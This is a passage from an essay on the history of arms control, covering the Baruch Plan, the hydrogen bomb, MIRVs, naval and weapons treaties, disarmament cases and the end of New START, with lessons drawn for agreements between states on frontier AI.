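Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the Soviet position to a card game. The Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information, then left the process and kept its bombs. Gromyko's sequence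 was no better for the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet programme. Stalin had put that programme on a crash footing in August 1945.

Some officials considered a smaller first step. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, suggested that the United States stop making bombs and impound those it had if the Soviet Union and Britain would also hold back. A year later Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, considered whether the United States should stop production at once. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, recounts that Tolman advised against it because the Soviets would say that production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had plenty of bombs, and because a later decision to resume would do serious diplomatic damage. The stockpile was tiny, and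 Wellerstein notes that the United States had no assembled weapons through 1947. The United States would therefore have lost little at first by halting production, but it could not have proved this to Moscow without revealing how weak it was.

The Soviet Union had a similar reason for secrecy, since an inspector looking for uranium would also have seen how badly the war had weakened the country. A 1972 study for the House of Representatives, available on govinfo, quotes the historian Adam Ulam's view that the regime feared exposing this weakness more than exposing its police state.

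The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that the delegation looked as if it opposed all verification. In November Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, which would have kept them subject to the veto, and Stalin agreed. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable, since a reasonable-sounding alternative also helped deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly.

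Baruch did not change his position. According to Time's *Atomic Age*, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands privately objected to American inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still backed his demand for an immediate showdown. The commission still adopted his report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The report had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

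Historians still disagree about whether better terms would have produced a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his own. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this and think the failure had several causes, any of which would have been enough. They think a deal would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in late 1945. One historian has suggested that his successors might have been more accommodating.

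Other accounts put more weight on American choices. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) emphasises that Truman and Baruch would not compromise and that Secretary of State James Byrnes regarded the bomb as a trump card. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe considers the plan a deliberate propaganda ploy. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he also blamed his own government for relying on United Nations forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

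The evidence about Stalin is the stronger of the two, because it rests on what he did as well as on Gromyko's memory. It still doesn't show how he would have answered an offer that required the United States to give something up at the start, since he never received one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a narrower lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the case for AI. They conclude that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

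In January 1952, according to an American chronology published by ICAAD, the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same moment. Both countries had atomic bombs by then, so under this proposal neither would have disarmed alone. But the Soviet Union still refused to let the control body interfere in a state's domestic affairs, and there was still no agreement. The dispute over inspection and the distrust between the two sides would probably have defeated the plan in 1946 even if they had agreed on the order of steps. The American lead made agreement harder still, because men like Groves and Byrnes thought it allowed them to wait.

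By 1956 the United States had roughly 3,700 warheads and the Soviet Union about 400. The United States still led by about nine to one, but it was no longer safe from atomic attack. Wallace had predicted this in a letter to Truman, reprinted in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace 1946). If another country had enough bombs to destroy the main American cities, he wrote, having ten times as many would not help much. The American monopoly had also brought little diplomatic benefit. Byrnes had turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not winning him concessions from the Soviets.

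### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led some American scientists and officials to call for a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and the amount of material that can be held together limits its power. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and designers can make it almost as large as they like. Nobody yet knew how to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee of scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired.

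On 30 October the eight members present unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the weapon and recommended more work on atomic bombs instead. They disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on Soviet restraint, and gave their reasons in two annexes. In one, Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a super bomb.

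Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the hydrogen bomb in even harsher moral terms, but proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test so complicated a weapon and others would probably detect the test. The proposal therefore avoided the need for inspection, the obstacle that had defeated the Baruch Plan. Nor did the United States or the Soviet Union have to go first, since neither had a hydrogen bomb to give up and each could resume work if the other tested.

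No one put the idea to the Soviet government, so we do not know what Moscow would have demanded. Opponents in the American government argued that the Soviets would build the bomb regardless. The Joint Chiefs thought it would be intolerable for an enemy to have the weapon when the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked his three senior advisers on the question whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he decided within minutes to go ahead. Less than four weeks later the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, although they had been studying designs since 1948.

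A second chance came in 1952, when American scientists had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb and a test date in November. A State Department panel on disarmament, which included Oppenheimer and Bush, suggested postponing the test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would conduct one. Bush argued that such an agreement would be self-policing, because a violation would be visible to everyone. The panel also disliked the timing, because the test would fall within days of a presidential election and a new president would inherit the consequences without having had any say. Truman's advisers rejected the delay. On 1 November the United States exploded a device equivalent to about ten million tons of TNT, some 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

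Two dates are used for the Soviet response to the American test. In August 1953, nine months after that test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, but its yield was only about 400,000 tons of TNT. In November 1955 it tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, a design that could in principle be made much larger. Zaidi and Dafoe use the later date, which makes the American lead three years.

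Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both Soviet weapons, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, would have taken it for a trick or for weakness and exploited it. He knew the programme from the inside, but in 1950 he was a young physicist and was not party to Stalin's decisions. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test, so if the test had been postponed, his successors might have been the ones to decide how to respond.

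Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued that the United States could have afforded to wait even if the Soviet Union had cheated. He reasoned that the Americans would have detected the first Soviet test and could have followed with their own before the Soviets had built up a useful stock. Meanwhile they would have had a large arsenal of atomic bombs, including a design tested in November 1952 with a yield equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT, more than that of the Soviet weapon tested the following summer. York's argument is persuasive on the military risk, but it relies on hindsight, because Truman's advisers did not know how quickly each side could move from a test to a usable weapon.

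Distrust was the main obstacle to an agreement. The committee had found a limit that required little or no inspection, and the American lead in atomic bombs offered some protection if the Soviet Union cheated. American officials nevertheless took the Soviet programme as given and never tested that assumption. Ten years after the 1952 decision, the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union more than 3,000. The Soviet Union had also exploded a bomb equivalent to about fifty million tons of TNT, five times as powerful as the first American hydrogen device.

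### Several warheads on one missile, 1969 to 1972

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles that could cross the world in half an hour. American engineers then developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send several warheads to different targets. The Pentagon wanted them partly to overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. American flight tests began in August 1968. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that scattered three warheads over one area, but it did not test true MIRVs until 1973.

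The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, when the American system was nearly ready and the Soviet one was years away. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging President Nixon to seek a mutual suspension of further deployment. The two delegations presented their terms that spring.

The United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded inspectors in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but to allow tests, with no inspectors. Each proposal favored the country that made it. Under the American terms, the Soviet Union could never have tested a MIRV, while the United States would have kept the knowledge from nearly two years of tests and could have stored finished warheads. Under the Soviet terms, Soviet engineers could have caught up in testing while the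 Americans could not deploy a weapon they had already developed.

A ban on all three activities was the obvious compromise, but it would have been hard to verify. The United States could follow test flights with radar and listening posts, so it could have checked that the Soviet Union was not developing the weapon. Verification was harder for the Soviet Union because the Americans had already done most of their testing. A missile with three warheads looks much like a missile with one when its nose cone is on, and satellite images cannot show what is inside. The Soviet Union would have had to rely on inspection, which it refused, or on what it could learn from American budgets and newspapers.

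It is also doubtful that the United States was willing to accept inspection. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that when the two countries discussed a missile freeze in 1964, American officials worried that inspecting re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets about warheads and devices for penetrating defences. They also report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation and later wrote a history of the period, believed that the Nixon administration had not seriously tried for a ban. The inspection demand of 1970 fits this pattern, but that alone does not prove the demand was insincere.

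The United States began deploying its first MIRVed missiles in June 1970, while the talks were under way. The agreement on offensive weapons that Nixon signed in May 1972, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit MIRVs. Coe and Vaynman explain that it counted launchers because satellites could reliably see silos and submarines, but not the missiles inside them. The competition then moved to the number of warheads on each missile.

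The Soviet Union started deploying its own MIRVs around 1975. Its missiles were larger than the American ones, so they could carry more warheads. The American Minuteman III carried three, while the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18s, which alone could deliver 3,080 warheads against the 1,054 silos that held American land-based missiles.

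This was dangerous for both countries. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles needed to attack 1,000 silos | Silos destroyed for each missile used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 667 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 5 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker runs out of missiles after destroying half of the other side's force, and the victim still has 500. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy everything in the silos and keep 800 missiles in reserve. Missiles with ten warheads are also better targets, since two warheads can now destroy ten. In a crisis, each side would have reason to fire before it lost its missiles, and would know that the other did too. Arms control specialists call this the pressure to "use them or lose them". The example exaggerates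 the danger in one respect. Both countries also had missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not easily find, so a first strike on the silos would not have prevented retaliation.

The United States gained from its lead for a few years. Its long-range strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s to around 10,000, while the Soviet total rose from about 2,000 to more than 6,000, although estimates vary with how analysts count bombs on aircraft. By 1980 American politicians were warning that Soviet MIRVs could destroy the American Minuteman missiles, a threat that a ban in 1970 might have prevented.

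The lead mattered more here than in the other two cases. The American government had a nearly finished weapon that its rival lacked, and it offered only terms that would have preserved that lead. Inspection was a real problem for both sides, but it also gave them an excuse not to look for a compromise. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the talks as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from all their land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

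## States that gave up or capped a weapon, and what followed

The United States refused to stop in 1946, 1950 and 1970, but it agreed to cap its battleships in 1922 and gave up biological weapons in 1969. South Africa dismantled nuclear bombs it had built in secret, and three former Soviet republics sent thousands of warheads to Russia. These cases are the main evidence against the claim that states resist giving up dangerous technologies, though the states gave up very different things and fared differently afterwards.

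### The Washington naval conference, 1921 to 1922

Britain ended the First World War with the largest navy, but the United States had the money and shipyards to overtake it. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and in 1919 President Wilson proposed more than fifty additional first-line ships. According to the U.S. Navy, these would have allowed the American fleet to overtake the British. Voters rejected Wilson's agenda in 1920. Senator William Borah and others in Congress pressed for a disarmament conference, the reference publisher EBSCO recounts.

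Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. Half of them were newly launched or still under construction. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. All five agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years.

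Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons, which its planners thought was the minimum needed to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. But American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates. The U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* explains that they learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept, and Hughes held out for it. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes gave up little by this, because he rightly expected that Congress wouldn't pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Without those bases, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan early in a war, so Japan dominated its own region despite its smaller navy.

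The United States could build more warships than any other country, but Congress did not want to pay for them, so an open race was worth much less to the United States than its shipbuilding capacity alone would suggest. Japan's motive for accepting limits was that its navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that Japan could not win a building race against the United States.

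The treaty provided for no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for battleships, which took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000 tons allowed for a single ship, but the bigger problem was that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers each country could have, so the countries competed in cruisers instead. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. One in London succeeded in 1930, but by then many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and its delegates walked out of a last conference in January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they would win any race that followed.

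The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that Washington talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing binding, and treats the naval treaty as a warning. It argues that the treaty favoured the country willing to leave, because the other signatories had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan then dropped. This is partly right about the Pacific bases that the United States had agreed not to fortify further, since Japan captured Guam and the Philippines within six months of entering the war. But the United States would probably not have been much stronger without a treaty. Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaties allowed, and in 1939, two years after the ban on fortifying had lapsed, the House of Representatives still refused money to improve the harbour at Guam.

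### Biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he asked for nothing in return. The army had been developing them since 1943 and held stocks of anthrax, tularemia and other agents. It had destroyed these stocks by 1973.

The better explanation for Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is that the United States did not need them. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas germ weapons were cheap enough for countries that could never afford a nuclear arsenal. A country with the strongest conventional and nuclear forces had more to lose than to gain if others came to see disease as a normal weapon. The decision was also popular at a time when critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The usual explanation is that germ weapons were useless, and they did have serious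 drawbacks, because germs take days to act and the wind may carry them the wrong way. But trials at sea in the 1960s had indicated that a single aircraft could spread an agent over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. Nixon kept the much larger stock of chemical weapons and promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

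The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making and storing these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then expanded its programme behind a network of civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

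Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had never believed that the United States had given up biological weapons. The United States could not prove to them that it had, just as it could not have proved a halt to bomb production in 1946. The lack of verification also let the Soviet Union cheat without being caught.

The R Street Institute also uses this case, and here its warning is more persuasive. The Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while others kept the treaty. But the United States, which had renounced these weapons three years before the treaty, did not rebuild its stocks when it learned of the Soviet programme. The cheating put everyone at risk from accidents and stolen strains, but it did not give Moscow a usable advantage over a country with thousands of nuclear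 warheads. A secret AI programme might give its owner such an advantage if frontier AI adds as much military power as its supporters expect.

### Chemical weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union had far more chemical weapons than anyone else, but by the late 1980s both had come to see them as a burden. Masks and suits protected trained soldiers fairly well, and both countries had nuclear weapons. Iraq had also shown, by gassing Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers, how easily smaller states could acquire chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, required members to destroy all their stocks.

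The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the biological convention, has inspectors. A permanent organisation in The Hague counts declared weapons, watches their destruction and visits chemical factories. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has done so. Russia and the United States held more than nine tenths of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, mainly because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive and people living near the sites objected to incinerators.

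Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, then went on using chlorine and sarin against its own people. This is one of the few clear cases in which a threat of force made a government surrender weapons, though Syria gave up only some of them. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) notes that Syria's violations did not lead other members to start using chemical weapons in war. Russia has used them to assassinate individuals, as Perkovich points out in *No Losers*. Both cases show that a government can hide small amounts, but as far as anyone knows, no member has rebuilt a stockpile like those of the Cold War.

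### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had made six bombs and some parts for a seventh by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and decided to end the programme. Engineers took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. The country joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

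Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to verify South Africa's disarmament after it had happened. They compared the enrichment plant's production records with the uranium that remained, visited military sites on request, and found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. They could check this because bomb uranium is a physical material that comes from very few plants, and because the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

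South Africa's government had wanted the bombs mainly to force Western countries to help if Soviet-backed forces threatened it. In 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and Soviet support for the region's wars was declining. De Klerk gave this reduced threat as his reason for giving up the bombs. Many observers suspect that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. Both motives favoured disarming at that time, so the timing cannot settle which was stronger. Nobody attacked South Africa afterwards and its isolation ended, although the end of apartheid contributed much more to that than disarmament did.

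### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine and 1,400 in Kazakhstan, along with 81 single-warhead missiles in Belarus. Russia had taken back the smaller battlefield weapons by mid-1992.

Ukraine gave up a valuable chance to become a nuclear power, but it never had a working deterrent of its own. The world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was on its land, guarded by Ukrainian troops, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had engineers who had designed some of the missiles, and they might have gained control of part of the force with a year or more of work. However, Ukraine had no industry that could replace ageing warheads, and the United States and Russia made clear that a nuclear Ukraine would be poor and isolated.

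In return for giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Ukraine received fuel for its power reactors, relief from debts to Russia, American money for dismantling and, in December 1994, the Budapest Memorandum. The United States, Britain and Russia promised in the memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. American officials had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar documents. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) allowed American inspectors to check the destruction of missiles and silos, and by the end of 1996 all the warheads were in Russia.

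Russia seized Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and was still fighting there in November 2026. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum, said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to disarm. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. The invasion supports his argument but doesn't prove it, because Ukraine might have faced sanctions or a Russian attack in the 1990s if it had tried to take control of the warheads. Kazakhstan gave up its warheads on similar terms, and Russia has not attacked it. Belarus became such a close ally of Russia that it now hosts Russian nuclear weapons.

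Ukraine's case is still a clear example of the commitment problem. Russia had reason to promise restraint while the warheads were in Ukraine, and less reason to keep that promise once they were gone. The other two signatories had never promised to fight, though they sent aid and weapons after 2022.

### Libya

When Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs in December 2003, it had bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It had not enriched any uranium or built a nuclear weapon, but it did have about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. American and British experts flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment out of the country in early 2004, and the IAEA checked what remained.

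Officials in the Bush administration attributed Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme to the invasion of Iraq, which had begun nine months earlier. Muammar Gaddafi may well have been frightened, and the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts that October showed him that his programme was no longer secret. But his government had been talking to American and British officials since 1999 and badly wanted an end to sanctions. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* counts Libya among the cases in which outside powers combined sanctions with inducements. Fear may have hastened the decision, but the prospect of trade and recognition gave Gaddafi a reason to make it.

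Gaddafi had both by 2006. In 2011 an uprising began, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels captured and killed him. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had used the disarmament deal to make Libya defenceless before invading it. After a nuclear test in January 2016, North Korea's state news agency said that Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein had met their ends because they had given up their nuclear programmes. Gaddafi's fall cannot explain why North Korea wanted a bomb, since it had tested its first in 2006. The lesson that disarming invites attack is also convenient for a government that had no wish to disarm. But other governments can draw the same lesson, and nobody has a good answer to it.

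American conduct elsewhere has made the problem worse. Perkovich observes that the United States has tended to leave agreements, whereas Russia has tended to cheat on them, and that the other parties were complying when the United States left the ABM Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran. The Quincy Institute reports the view that Russia and China trust American commitments less because the United States withdrew from the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, and because of the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

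### The end of New START

The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear stockpiles from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to a few thousand each. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, Woolf (2026) explains that as relations improved, each government decided it could meet its needs with fewer weapons, and the treaties then recorded those lower numbers. Perkovich argues that American military leaders and senators usually support a treaty only in exchange for money for other weapons, and the Obama administration promised about $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex while it sought votes for New START.

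New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 74% below the 6,000 that the first START treaty had permitted. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, ending inspections and data exchanges, but said it would respect the limits. The last published counts, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, were 1,549 Russian warheads in September 2022 and 1,419 American ones in March 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024.

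In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. The same day Trump wrote that experts should instead work on a new and better treaty, which the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026) took as a refusal. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports the American objections that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which it has many more than the United States, or China's growing arsenal. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) adds that an extension would have bound only the United States, because Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty.

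But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told a Senate committee that Russia could add warheads to existing missiles faster than the United States if both sides abandoned the limits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds of warheads. A leading state that drops a cap to gain freedom may find that its rival can use that freedom sooner.

Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but no talks followed. In August the Pentagon was preparing guidance that would give more weight to tactical weapons but might weaken the case for a larger strategic force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control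 Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

China had always refused to join such talks until the United States and Russia made deep cuts. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no limits and no timetable. Trump said that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him to do, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). At the meeting he said of nuclear weapons, "It’s not an easy thing to do – give them up," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). His account of the Chinese offer may be loose, but it shows why a cap is hard to negotiate, since the follower will not accept one that leaves it behind and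 the leader will not give up its lead to get one. Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the others cut first, which may be a small opening.

### Testing the usual explanations

Scholars and officials usually explain cases like these in five ways: the state had little military use for the weapon, the threat that justified it had gone, a new government took over, outsiders offered promises or rewards, or the state feared that the weapon would spread. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits.

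| Case | Little military use | Threat had gone | New government | Outside promises or rewards | Fear of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American battleships, 1922 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| American and Russian chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Russia only | Partly | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Perhaps, to its successor |
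| Ukraine | Partly | No | Yes, a new state | Yes | No |
| Libya | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

Low military value best explains these cases, but the explanation can't be proved wrong if we call a weapon useless because a state gave it up. The evidence has to come from before the decision, and for biological weapons that evidence was mixed. The United States did have a substitute for them in 1969, its nuclear weapons, which were also a substitute for chemical weapons. South Africa had no substitute, but its bombs no longer served the political purpose it had built them for. None of these states gave up the weapon its security mainly depended on.

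The battleship is harder to explain this way, because in 1922 most admirals still thought that battleships decided wars. But the United States only had to accept a cap that left it equal to Britain and well ahead of Japan, a much smaller sacrifice than giving battleships up. The naval cap is a closer precedent for frontier AI than the destruction of germ weapons, because governments expect AI to matter more each year and have no obvious substitute for it.

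The disappearance of a threat explains why South Africa disarmed, but not why Ukraine did, since Ukraine still bordered the country it feared most. A new government helped in several cases, though not always because the new leaders were more peaceful. Nixon and Harding had not committed themselves to the programmes they inherited, and de Klerk was preparing to leave power. Libya, however, disarmed under the same ruler who had started its programme.

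Promises and rewards persuaded Ukraine and Libya to disarm, and foreign forces later attacked both. Two cases are too few to prove that disarming caused the attacks, and neither country had given up a usable arsenal. But a government will still remember these cases when a stronger rival offers it assurances. They matter more to a follower than to a leader, because a leader that caps one technology usually has other ways to defend itself.

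Of the explanations, only fear of spread gives the leading state its own reason to want a limit. Nixon could give up germ weapons because they would have helped weak states more than strong ones. As long as frontier AI takes billions of dollars of chips to build, it favors strong states, because few states can afford the chips and the United States has the most. That could change if copied models or cheaper training put dangerous abilities within reach of small states and private groups. The United States would then have a stronger interest in restricting those abilities, but by then others might already have many of the models.

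## Whether threats to build more bring a rival to negotiate

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because its navy minister believed it would lose a building race with the United States. But when President Truman decided in 1950 to develop a hydrogen bomb, without making an accompanying offer, the Soviet Union responded within four weeks by ordering its own. The prospect of an American build-up can therefore lead a rival to negotiate or to speed up its weapons programme, and anyone who hopes to press China into an AI agreement needs to know which response to expect.

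### Why a threat needs a promise

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished threats that deter from threats that compel. A state that deters wants its rival not to start something, so it prepares its defences and waits. To compel a rival to act, for instance by removing missiles it has already deployed, a state usually has to begin something costly and keep it up until the rival complies. It also has to make clear how much it wants and set a deadline that the rival has time to meet, because without a deadline the rival has no need to comply.

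Either kind of threat fails without an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" stops an intruder only if he believes he will be safe once he stops. A guard proves this every day by not shooting. A state that orders its rival back a mile has no such record, and the rival may suspect a demand for a second mile will follow. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the book, Schelling adds that the victim must believe the pain depends on its own behaviour.

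Schelling's example of successful pressure is from June 1945, when French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes. Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended on those supplies, so they withdrew. Truman had made one clear demand, and he could start and stop the pressure with an order.

A threat to build weapons is harder to stop. Suppose that giving up its missiles would cost a rival 10, and that facing the new missiles would cost it 30. Let *p* be the probability that the threatening state builds them if the rival refuses a deal, and *q* the probability that it builds them even if the rival agrees. Refusing costs the rival 30*p* on average and agreeing costs it 10 + 30*q*, so it agrees only if

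*p* − *q* > 1/3

Suppose a rival loses 30 if the weapon is built and 10 from the agreement itself. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon is built if the rival refuses, and *q* the chance that it is built even if the rival agrees. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the rival's expected loss is 27 if it refuses and 13 if it agrees, so it agrees. If *q* rises to 0.7, the expected loss from agreeing is 31 and the rival refuses, although the threat is as credible as before. Money, factories and test flights raise *p*, but they also raise *q* because they create jobs and careers that depend on the weapon.

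The rival may also be able to arm in response. If it could spend 5 on a counter-weapon that reduced the harm from the new missiles from 30 to 5, its average loss from refusing the offer would be only 9.5 when *p* is 0.9, so it would build the counter-weapon and ignore the offer.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow, and President Johnson was under pressure to match them. He wanted a treaty instead, because a race in defences would be expensive and unpopular, but he feared conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea in 1967. In June 1968 the Senate voted to fund an American system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to talk. Supporters of the system credited the vote, although three days was little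 time for the Soviet leadership to change its mind.

*The Purposes of Arms Control*, by the historian John Maurer, traces what happened next inside the American government. In March 1969 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a system called Safeguard with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50 to 50 over the first phase of two sites, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest any time soon, so he began to favor a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. In April 1970 the United States proposed limits of one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle at once.

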